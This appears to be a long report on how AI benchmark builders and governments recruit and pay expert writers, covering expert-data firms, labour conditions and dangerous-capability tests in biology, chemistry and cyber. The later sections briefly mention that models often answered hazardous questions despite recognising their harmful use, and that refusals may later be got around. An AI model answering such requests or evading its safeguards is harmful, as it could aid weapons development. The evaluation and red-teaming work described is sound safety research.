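When evidence is easy to find, the buyer should pay equally for proof that the item is sound and proof that it is flawed. Each expert then looks for evidence of what she already believes, and a thorough search that finds none is a useful sign that she may be wrong. When evidence is hard to find, rewarding only one kind works better. If the buyer pays only for proof of flaws, reviewers who think an item is sound have a reason to look for evidence that would change the decision. The bug bounty for Humanity's Last Exam worked roughly this way.

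The model assumes that the evidence is conclusive and that nobody can fake it. This is nearly true for a calculation with a wrong step, but much less so for the question about snakeflies. An expert can't easily prove that no record of adults feeding on nectar exists, so a reviewer could spend days searching the literature, be right, and still earn nothing.

### Paying more in niche fields

For KINA, Jin and colleagues pay more for niche disciplines, which they call "scarcity-aware pricing", but they give no amounts. They set the bonus separately for each discipline, using a pilot to estimate the cost of effort and how much effort improves the chance of winning.

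Extra base pay can persuade a forestry geneticist to take part, while a larger bonus gives her a reason to be careful once she has agreed. The formula covers only the bonus, which may have to be very large in small fields, where checking takes longer and few people can judge the result. If careful work costs her $40 and raises her chance of winning the bonus by only ten percentage points, the bonus has to exceed $400.

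A builder who can't afford that can settle for careful work from most reviewers instead of all of them. KINA uses a more general version of the formula to do this in niche disciplines. If careful work costs 70% of reviewers $12 or less and raises their chance of earning the bonus by 0.25, a $48 bonus is enough for that 70%.

KINA's budget suggests its typical bonus was modest. The whole project cost about $100,000, or $111 per published item. Since the flat-pay phase alone covered about 1,000 submissions, the project must have spent less than $100 per submission on average, including pay for the writing. A bonus above $80 would have used up nearly all of that. So either careful reviewing cost most reviewers well under $20, or many of the bonuses were smaller than the formula requires.

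*INCLUDE-2.0* pays more for breadth, adding 5% to the payment for questions from one or two subject areas and 10% for three or more. For 1,000 questions at $0.65 each, a third subject area raises the total from $682.50 to $715. The extra $32.50 might persuade someone who already has old exam papers in a third subject to include them, but it would hardly pay anyone to find new ones.

Whether a bonus makes people careful is a separate question from whether a premium attracts people from neglected fields. To answer the second question, a test builder would have to raise the rate in some niche disciplines, leave it unchanged in others, and count how many qualified people signed up in each.

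## Do companies that train models outbid those that test them?

A lawyer who can write a hard question and a rubric for marking the answers can sell that skill to people who train models and to people who test them. Buyers of training data usually offer more than academic test builders do, but they don't clearly outbid the builders of the best-funded tests. The large AI developers buy both training data and tests.

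### The market for expertise

AI developers buy much of this work through expert-data companies, which recruit professionals to write and grade material for training or testing models. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI are among the best known. According to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, but AI developers asked for professionals so often that it changed its business. OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients, and Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* also names Meta as one.

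Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025 and at $20 billion in November 2026. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company now wants Chinese model developers as customers too. Its competitors are also growing. Handshake, a recruiting company that moved into training data, said its annual revenue rate nearly doubled in early 2026, from $550 million to more than $1 billion by April, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026).

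The companies' headcounts make the workforce look larger than it is. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive puts the company's network at more than five million experts (Foody, 2026). But in July 2026 Mercor was paying about 30,000 contractors a total of about $4 million a day, according to a New York Times figure quoted by Human Resources Director. Those contractors were about 0.6% of the network and earned an average of about $133 a day. Mercor's advertised rates averaged $74 an hour in late 2025, so a typical contractor may have been working less than two hours a day.

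Developers used to pay many people to write sample answers for chatbots and grade the answers the chatbots gave. Dzieza reports that this produced models that sounded clever but were still unreliable. Programming was the exception, because software can check whether code works, which lets a model learn by trial and error. No program can check a financial analysis in the same way, so developers began paying professionals to write detailed criteria to replace that check. They have spent billions of dollars on these criteria.

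Some of the specialists they look for have very narrow expertise. Recent Mercor postings asked for a physicist who specialises in general relativity and a doctor with experience of primary care in Rwanda. The organisers of an open call like the one for Humanity's Last Exam have to rely on such people choosing to submit questions.

### The same rubric can train a model or test it

Suppose the laboratory specialist who wrote the potassium question sells it to an expert-data company, along with a sample answer and the three-point rubric for the note to the doctor. A developer could use these to train a model. The model writes many versions of the note, software scores each one against the rubric, and training makes the model more likely to write notes like those that scored three points. The developer could instead test a finished model by scoring its note and reporting the result. The specialist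 does the same work either way and may never learn how the developer used it.

Contractors' scoring guides are used both to train models and to test them, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's similar description of its outside data workers, who choose preferred answers for training, evaluate answers against a range of criteria, and try to provoke unsafe ones. Foody writes that Mercor's customers all draw on the same experts and evaluation methods.

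The work can be as demanding as writing for a hard benchmark. Some projects pay for "stumpers", requests that make a model fail, so the writer faces the same problem as under adversarial filtering. In others, a team of bankers or consultants spends days inventing a company's emails, slides and financial forecasts. Another team then looks for tasks that a model can't do with those documents, and writes rubrics and ideal answers for those tasks.

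Some companies that sell training data also build tests. Scale AI helped to organise Humanity's Last Exam, and Mercor publishes its own benchmarks along with *A benchmark map of the US economy*. Both have the staff and contacts to do this well. But they also have something to gain when a benchmark shows models failing, because developers may then buy more data.

### Advertised pay

The best current figures on pay by field come from a job board. For AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the site reads the public listings of AI training platforms every hour. On 4 December 2026, 3,988 open roles stated an hourly rate. The table shows the platforms with the highest and lowest median rates in each field:

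| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

These figures cover roles in any country, which probably explains part of the gap. Among roles open to US residents, the widest gap was in a broad group that combines law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI's median of $300 was 12.5 times Volga Partners' $24. In the typical kind of work, the highest-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying.

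The 12.5 figure needs some caution because, with a group that broad, it may compare one platform's surgeons with another's bookkeepers. Surge AI's median for finance alone was $180, and no platform had a higher median in medicine or law, so the $300 probably depends on a few well-paid roles that the site left out of the separate fields. But even within finance the gap was tenfold, so pay depends heavily on the platform.

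News stories tend to quote the top of the range. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October, almost three times the median for law on the best-paying platform. *Human Labor Behind AI*, a conference paper, reports a more typical figure of $74 an hour, the average across 223 Mercor postings from a single day in December 2025.

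The table below sets the training market's offers beside what some tests have paid:

| Work | Hourly pay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers for ExpertQA | $15 plus bonuses | Paid by the test builder |
| Checking claims for DeepFact | about $30 | Paid by the test builder, on average |
| Writing and checking GPQA questions | about $95 | Paid by the test builder, including bonuses |
| Mercor postings, December 2025 | $74 | Average advertised rate |
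| Mathematics and science roles open to US residents, December 2026 | $90 | Median advertised rate |

GPQA's 2023 pay would still be competitive. A PhD student who checked claims for DeepFact could have earned about three times as much from model-training work, if she could get it at the advertised rate.

### What people actually earn

An advertised rate covers only the hours a company agrees to pay for. Suppose a chemist takes a job training AI models at $90 an hour and gets 20 paid hours, after ten unpaid hours of interviews, qualification tests and waiting for tasks. She earns $1,800 for 30 hours, or $60 an hour. A test builder that paid $65 for every hour, including the screening, would pay her more for her time despite its lower advertised rate.

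Unpaid time is common, at least in ordinary data work. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the labour union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. More than half were not paid for taking the tests that qualified them for jobs. Among independent contractors, 56% were not paid for training.

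The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour, or $20.50 for independent contractors. These figures don't show what a radiologist on Mercor earns, because the respondents worked mostly for companies such as Telus and GlobalLogic, where many people rate search results and chatbot answers. The survey may also have attracted people with complaints, because the organisers found respondents through social media and workers' networks.

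There is less evidence on specialists' earnings, but it is more favourable. In Esposito and Zhang's data from micro1, professionals earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. One Mercor contractor told Advisor Perspectives that they would never make as much money again.

Older studies of data work describe a much lower-paid workforce. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a 2023 TIME report that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimated median of $1.77 an hour on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers on digital gig work and found repeated reports of low pay, unfair conditions and lack of recognition.

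Not every company followed that model. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) describes firms in India, Nepal and Kenya that moved away from tiny one-off tasks and invested in training their workers. But the low-paid work continues. Casilli (2025), in *New Report by AFP*, reproduces an October 2025 report by the news agency AFP that described people sorting thousands of crime-scene images so that a model could learn to write autopsy reports. Such work generally paid just a few dollars.

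### Who stays, and how carefully they work

Specialists earn far more than those workers, but many have little more job security. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist interviewed by Dzieza, started a well-paid Mercor project that managers paused two days later and then cancelled. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being hired for and dismissed from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

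The buyers' habits explain much of this. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from chemists. It then pauses the project to see whether the data helped, and may return wanting only organic chemists or switch to another supplier. A senior employee of one data company told Dzieza that data companies often get little notice themselves.

When work arrives without warning and runs out quickly, it goes to whoever is at the computer. Dzieza's interviewees describe leaving dinner or working late at night to claim tasks before others did. People who depend on the income will put up with this, but a hospital specialist with two free evenings a month mostly can't, however good her questions are. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the workforce includes full-time professionals who do the work in their spare hours, so the arrangement doesn't exclude them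 altogether.

Pay cuts probably drive away the people with the best alternatives. In November 2025, Mercor ended a video-tagging project for Meta that paid $21 an hour, then invited thousands of the same workers to do the same job for $16. Katya turned it down and applied to a coffee shop. Video tagging is general work, but specialists had similar complaints. Katya's rate for writing rubrics fell by $8 an hour while the tasks got harder. Amanda Brown, a biology professor who worked through Mercor and Handshake, told the New York Times that the hours had grown sharply and the deadlines had tightened.

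Tight deadlines also affect the quality of the questions. One retail expert's target time for writing stumpers about inventory dashboards fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. In the union survey, 69% of workers had target times, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately.

One contractor interviewed for that survey had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if it didn't. A writer in that position who is running out of time has a strong reason to submit a question with a doubtful answer key, because the model may be marked wrong for a correct answer. None of these accounts measures error rates, so how often this happens is unknown.

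Monitoring adds to the pressure. Mercor contractors had to install Insightful, a program that recorded their computer activity and could label some of their time unproductive. Chris, a television producer, worried that managers would drop him for being slow, so he switched the program off while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he ran over the target time. A test builder who used such timesheets to budget for hard questions would therefore underestimate how long those questions take.

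Data companies defend the software as a way to count hours accurately and stop people from using AI. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can extend, pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. In response to Fowler's essay, the company said it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. By March 2026, workers had filed three class-action lawsuits against Mercor in six months, arguing that its control over them made them employees.

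All of this comes from people who chose to talk. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, about one for every thousand people Mercor pays. Their accounts are good evidence that these practices exist, but not of how common the practices are among, say, doctors.

### What the contracts forbid

A contract could keep specialists away from independent tests by requiring them to work for only one company. Neither Dzieza nor the union study reports such a clause. Dzieza found that workers waiting for a Mercor project routinely signed up with Handshake, micro1 and other competitors, which suggests that such clauses are not the norm.

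The confidentiality terms are strict, however. Workers often don't know who the client is, and if they find out, they aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement let people describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in a field to improve models for a leading AI lab. A neurologist could presumably write for a public benchmark under those terms, but she would risk breaching them by reusing a question, or perhaps even by explaining which kinds of question models had failed.

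Secrecy also makes good writers harder to find. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an AI researcher writes that a friend can't list his data work on his résumé. Someone who has written a hundred excellent rubrics may have nothing to show a test builder, who then has to screen her from scratch. Experts for *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, even though they had an average of 14 years' experience.

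Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that this silence also holds down pay, since workers can't use their experience to ask for more. If he is right, confidentiality makes specialists cheaper for test builders to hire and harder to identify.

### Work that a chatbot wrote

The retail expert with the shrinking deadlines eventually turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to word a request they themselves couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-generated and make it sound more human. Data companies forbid this, and their staff told Dzieza they fight constantly to keep AI-written work out. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human judgements for training models, Scale AI and the translation company Translated took steps to stop annotators from using AI.

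Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often specialists on these platforms submit AI-written work. The available figures are for ordinary crowd workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of crowd workers use language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions.

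Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. This figure doesn't measure the share of answers that were AI-written, and it partly depends on which researchers knew what to look for. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed AI-written answers. Most relied on clues such as an AI-like style or an unusually fast answer, which a careful cheat can avoid. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

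The rate among specialists could be higher or lower. They have more to lose if a company catches them using a chatbot, but their tasks take hours longer, so using one saves them more time.

The damage to a test depends on how its builder selects and marks the questions. If a chatbot supplies a wrong answer key and the tested models make the same mistake, adversarial filtering will remove the question. In an open-ended task without such a filter, a chatbot's rubric may list only the points that chatbots usually make, so models will score well even if they miss what a good lawyer would have noticed. In *Xpertbench*, specialists rewrote the model-drafted rubrics, which reduces this risk.

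### Does training work take writers away from tests?

No study appears to have measured the net effect. According to Rutgers, Wolfe and Dangol's paper looks at how data companies see the future of expertise. *Human Labor Behind AI* analyses job postings, and the union study covers pay and conditions. None of them examines whether specialists who take training work write fewer test questions.

The main reason to expect companies that train models to draw question writers away from testing is money. At Mercor's July 2026 rate of spending, the prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam would last three hours, and KINA's budget of about $100,000 would last 36 minutes. Foody expects demand for specialised knowledge to keep growing as models improve. If only a few dozen people in the world can write a good question on some topic, one large training project could hire most of those who are willing.

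But a test builder doesn't have to outbid the whole market. LifeSciBench needed 173 writers, and Mercor pays more than 170 times as many contractors. Many people who want training work also can't get enough of it. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three, which Dzieza found was not unusual. A test builder could hire some of the people the platforms turn down or leave waiting, many of whom already know how to write a rubric. OpenAI recruited the LifeSciBench scientists through an outside company, much as developers buy training data.

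Test builders can also offer specialists public credit, which companies can't offer for confidential training work. Authorship appeals mainly to academics, as it did with Humanity's Last Exam, so training companies probably compete more strongly for bankers and practising lawyers.

Competition for writers also shifts between fields. A linguist who had written rubrics steadily for a year lost the work in late 2025. When he looked for more, he found requests only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. At that point, someone building a medical benchmark would have faced much more competition for writers than someone building a linguistics one.

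But the linguist was available because models had become too good at his subject. He had been writing three or four rubrics a week, and by the end he struggled to finish one. At the same weekly pay, each rubric cost three or four times as much as before. A test builder who hired him would have had the same problem, unless the benchmark accepted questions that models could already answer.

Experienced writers may also reuse ideas that they have already sold. A lawyer who has written 50 questions that stump models on one trap in contract law will probably think of that trap again when she writes for a public benchmark. If a developer has trained its model on those 50 questions, the model may avoid that trap but still fall into others, and the benchmark will overstate how well the model handles contract law. Her confidentiality agreement may prevent her from warning the people who run the benchmark.

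## How do governments find specialists to test for dangerous capabilities?

Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions about weapons and virology, two of the subjects governments most want to test. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or break into a power company's network. Much of the knowledge these tests cover is dual-use, meaning the same laboratory skill can serve a vaccine project or an attack.

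Whoever builds a test for dangerous capabilities has to pick the question writers, check who they are and control where their drafts go. An open call is a poor way to collect these questions because it would invite thousands of strangers to type dangerous details into a website, which would pass them on to several companies' models.

Governments have few specialists to choose from. In AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), people who worked on one virology test put the number of virologists from top programmes at a few hundred. Anyone who works with pathogens such as anthrax needs special training, medical monitoring and a series of official approvals, so practical experience with them is even rarer.

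Government rules on citizenship and security clearance can shrink the pool further. Suppose a country has 500 virologists who could write good questions, and 100 of them have the time. If 60 of those are citizens, and a quarter of the citizens hold a clearance or are willing to apply for one, 15 remain. Only those 15 can write the secret questions, but all 100 can write the rest, so the supply of writers depends heavily on how much of the test has to be secret.

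### Writing around the dangerous details

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from March 2024, is a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They first mapped the stages of an attack, then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know. Where that knowledge was too dangerous to publish, they asked about something close to it, such as an earlier stage of research or a related topic. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

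The project also checked its questions for security risks and dropped any that a specialist flagged as sensitive. In biology and chemistry, two more specialists read each question to decide whether it was safe to publish. Outside lawyers helped to check the test against US export controls, which restrict the sharing of some technical information with foreigners. The 1,932 published questions in biology and chemistry therefore needed at least 3,864 extra readings, which a history test wouldn't need.

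The screening removed only 122 biology questions and left 1,520, which raised the cost of each published question by about 8%. WMDP as a whole cost more than $200,000, or about $48 a question, compared with $8,000 in the invented example of commissioned questions. It was probably so cheap because the writers didn't have to come up with questions that a model would get wrong.

Li and colleagues withheld the 122 sensitive questions from publication and used them to test whether the public ones were a fair substitute. Two open-weight models scored about the same on both sets, both before and after the researchers removed much of the models' hazardous knowledge through a technique called unlearning. But both sets came from the same project, and a score of 50% on 122 questions has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

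The published WMDP scores are out of date. According to AI Frontiers, human experts scored 60% and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored about 87%. Even when WMDP came out, the open-weight model Yi-34B answered 76% of the biology questions correctly. Li and colleagues argue that a low score probably means a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a high score doesn't prove that the model could turn its knowledge into a plan. A government can therefore use WMDP to rule out danger from a weak model, but can learn little from it about a strong one.

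WMDP's coverage is also uneven. It has 2,225 questions on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry, and some chemistry categories have only 15 to 21. It has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons. A shortage of willing physicists could explain that, but so could the legal restrictions on the subject.

### Fifty-seven virologists

WMDP mostly tests a model's theoretical knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025, covers problems that arise in laboratory work. AI Frontiers reports that 57 virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, an average of between five and six each. Many of the questions came from niche problems in the virologists' own experiments, and many include images. The writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a web search.

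In the invented example, 15 virologists were available for secret work, about a quarter as many as this test used. SecureBio could recruit more widely because the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

The organisers also needed virologists to take the test, and gave them questions from their own subfields that they had neither written nor reviewed. Each question therefore needed a writer, a reviewer and a test-taker who all knew the same narrow subject, and these are hard to find in a subfield with a dozen active researchers.

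In those first results, GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 75%. OpenAI's o3 scored at the 95th percentile. Developers have since replaced all three models, but the test is still in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a 279-question version and uses the 107 questions that don't need images. It ranks Beam among the highest performers and reports that the experts scored 21.1% on those questions.

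That is a strikingly low score for experts. Random guessing on WMDP, which has four options per question, would score 25%, so the virology test presumably uses a stricter form of multiple choice. The questions may also be very hard for anyone who hasn't run the relevant experiment. Or some answer keys may reflect one laboratory's habits, and other virologists may have good reasons to disagree.

The models' results are mild evidence that the answer keys are correct. If many keys were arbitrary, a model would have no obvious way to match them more often than most virologists do. But the models and the question writers may have learned from the same papers, so they could share the same mistakes.

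Like other tests, dangerous-capability tests become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many tasks in such benchmarks no longer provide useful information about the best models. A harder group of tasks still does, and the models' recent gains are concentrated there. Governments therefore need to replace the uninformative tasks with the kind of questions that take the most expertise to write.

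Another approach is to test people who use the models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity and compared those who had language models with those who had only the internet. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, ran the study with SecureBio and two universities. It reports that novices with AI beat trained experts on several of the benchmarks. This approach comes closer to measuring how much a model helps someone without training, which is what a government wants to know. Novices are also easy to recruit, but specialists still have to write and mark the tasks and supply the expert scores for comparison.

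### Britain offers a bounty

In late 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, tried something like an open call by offering a bounty for new evaluations. Applicants submitted designs for review by the institute's technical staff, and those whose designs were approved received £2,000 for computing costs. A finished task that met the criteria would earn £100 to £200 per hour of development, or roughly £3,000 to £15,000 in total. At the top rate, £15,000 pays for 75 hours.

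The institute moved the first deadline from 30 November to 14 December because more people were interested than it had expected. Final submissions were due by 15 March 2025.

However, the bounty covered only tests of autonomous systems, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet. AISI also tests whether models can help with cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, but the bounty didn't invite the public to write those tests. The response shows that public money can attract people who build software tests. It is much weaker evidence that the same offer would attract chemical weapons specialists, even if the government were willing to advertise for them.

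The institute also offered grants of up to £200,000 around the same time, but these were for research on AI risks across society, not only for testing models.

The British government can pay an outside organisation to find specialists. In April 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) announced that AISI needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the experts for the next *International AI Safety Report*. The department awarded the £720,000 contract in May. These experts were to write a report, but AISI could recruit writers of test questions the same way.

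AISI does much of its testing with its own staff. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls it the world's largest government team for research on AI safety and security. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its US counterpart, CAISI. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

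### The US centre hires contractors

The US centre, part of the standards agency NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most documents use, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Developers give CAISI access to their models under voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, which allow testing before release. The tests can take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The agreements don't provide the government with people to write the test questions.

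The centre sought contractors to develop chemical and biological tests, inviting bids on 22 April 2025 in NIST's *DEVELOP EVALUATIONS AND BENCHMARKS FOR ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES* (2025). Bids were due 17 days later, on 9 May, which favoured organisations that already had specialists. NIST planned to choose several contractors for one year, with four optional one-year extensions.

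SecureBio won one of these contracts in August 2025, under which the government may spend up to $3 million. Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA* lists a single order, from October 2025, for $331,800. At the invented price of $8,000 per hard question, that would buy 41 questions. Signature Science (2025), a Texas company with expertise in biological and chemical threats, announced a similar agreement that October, also for up to $3 million.

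DualChem, a chemistry test that the centre developed with Scale AI, is the best public example of what it gets from its partners. The two announced their partnership in February 2025, and the test came out 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts curated the 600 questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale AI tested about 30 leading models, which generally got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

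Scale AI's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose the subject and that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. Scale AI sells this kind of work, so he has a commercial reason to say this. But if he is even roughly right, a shortage of chemists isn't what stops the government from having more tests like DualChem.

The centre can also turn to other parts of the government. It develops methods and runs evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Department of Energy's laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons, so their staff include people with clearance who can judge a nuclear question, and no private test builder has access to such specialists.

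### The EU puts the work out to tender

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, buys its expertise through a tender, a public competition for contracts. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total at €9,080,000, split into six contracts called lots. Five lots cover specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and wider risks to society. Bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

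The CBRN lot was worth €1.8 million and the cyberattack lot €2 million, according to the forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. For each of the five risks, the European Commission wanted thresholds for concern, new evaluation tools, and workshops on how harm might occur. The Commission's *TECHNICAL ASSISTANCE FOR AI SAFETY* specified that these tools would be "private to the Commission".

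FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three more organisations as subcontractors. The work will take three years and includes threat models, benchmarks, attempts to get past models' safeguards, and regular briefings. Technopolis Group, a consulting firm, announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* that it would take on the risks to society.

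The €1.8 million for CBRN comes to €600,000 a year over three years, shared among six organisations. If it is split equally among the four kinds of threat, each gets €150,000 a year. The money has to cover the workshops and briefings as well as the tests. It could pay for several specialists' time in each field, but hardly for a project on the scale of LifeSciBench, which had 173 writers and 453 validators.

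### One supplier for several customers

SecureBio is part of both the US and the European programmes. SecureBio (2026) describes the EU work as its second major government contract for biological tests. It will give the Commission existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and develop new ones to fill gaps. It will also recruit experts to sit the tests so that the Commission can compare their scores with those of models. According to *2025 in Review*, SecureBio also licenses tests to several leading AI developers.

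Sharing tests makes sensible use of scarce specialists. If 57 virologists have already written a good test, each government has little reason to find another 57. Shared tests also let officials in Washington and Brussels compare results. Governments already work together on other kinds of testing. For example, the UK and the European Commission have run a joint exercise on AI agents with bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

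But every customer also gets the same mistakes in the test. If a virology answer key is wrong, the US government, the Commission and the developer may all reach the same wrong conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation. A developer that licenses a test can also see how its model does before any official runs the test. That is a good reason for the Commission to want private tools as well, even though they will take more of the specialists' time.

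Small suppliers may also neglect subjects further from their own. In the forum post *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a researcher with a PhD in chemistry argues that people who test AI models tend to assume that work on biosecurity covers chemical security too, and worries that problems specific to chemistry will get lost. WMDP fits this complaint, as it has almost four biology questions for every chemistry question. DualChem has since narrowed the gap in the US, because the government asked for chemistry.

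### What secrecy costs

Outsiders found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. Only the government and its contractors can read the questions in a secret test, so outsiders can't check them for errors.

Errors also do more harm in tests for dangerous capabilities, because they make models look safer than they are. If 15% of the answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model scores only about 85%, so officials who restrict only models that score above 90% would leave it unrestricted.

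Comparing AI models with human experts partly corrects for faulty questions, because the experts lose marks on them too. But the usefulness of the comparison depends on what score counts as cause for concern. AI Frontiers criticizes some companies for setting that score so high that a real virologist with enough skill to cause serious harm might not reach it.

Refusals can mislead officials in a similar way. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. In its early tests, AISI (2024) recorded whether a model complied with a harmful request separately from whether its answers were correct. It also used a language model to mark some answers and, where necessary, compared its marking with that of humans on a sample. Automated marking saves specialists' time, which matters more when few people are allowed to see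 the answers.

Li and colleagues built WMDP partly because they thought private tests were holding back research. Developers' own tests covered a few specific routes to harm, so a reassuring result on those gave little information about the others. Outsiders can't point out a missing route if they don't know which ones a test covers.

In the US, even the test results have become harder to see. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Later that month, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) responded to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Transformer also reports that the administration stopped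 CAISI from publishing model assessments that month.

CAISI did publish some work. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and DualChem followed in October. But without a report on a US model, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found nothing, found something alarming or never ran the test. This may also partly explain why AISI gets more public credit for finding vulnerabilities.

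### What secrecy buys

The main argument for secrecy is that a good set of questions and answers about weapons would help someone who wanted to build one. Li and colleagues accepted this argument and left their most sensitive questions out of their benchmark, even though it was meant to be open.

Secrecy also keeps a test useful for longer. Fenkell argues that models learn widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that models haven't been trained on. If a government's test leaked into training data, a model might score well without being able to help with anything beyond the test, and officials could restrict the model unnecessarily.

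Officials can also ask better questions than outsiders. An official who knows from intelligence reports which step a real weapons programme failed at can test whether a model helps with that step, which a public test has to leave out. Li and colleagues found that public questions can substitute for private ones, but they tested this with 122 questions and two fairly weak models, long before today's systems.

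A government could give outsiders some reason to trust its scores without publishing its questions. It could have a second team of cleared specialists answer a sample of them, then publish how often the team disagreed with the answer key. That would reveal nothing about weapons, but it would take more time from specialists who are already scarce.

CAISI is also looking for technical solutions. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces CAISI's joint research with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computing between organisations. Such software could, in principle, let a government run secret questions on a company's secret model without either side seeing the other's material, but it wouldn't help anyone check the answers.

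### Too few specialists or too few jobs?

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the government struggles to recruit people, especially experts in testing, who could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", or temporary periods of service.

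Kratsios was talking about pay and experts in testing in general. He didn't say how many jobs were vacant or that the country had too few virologists.

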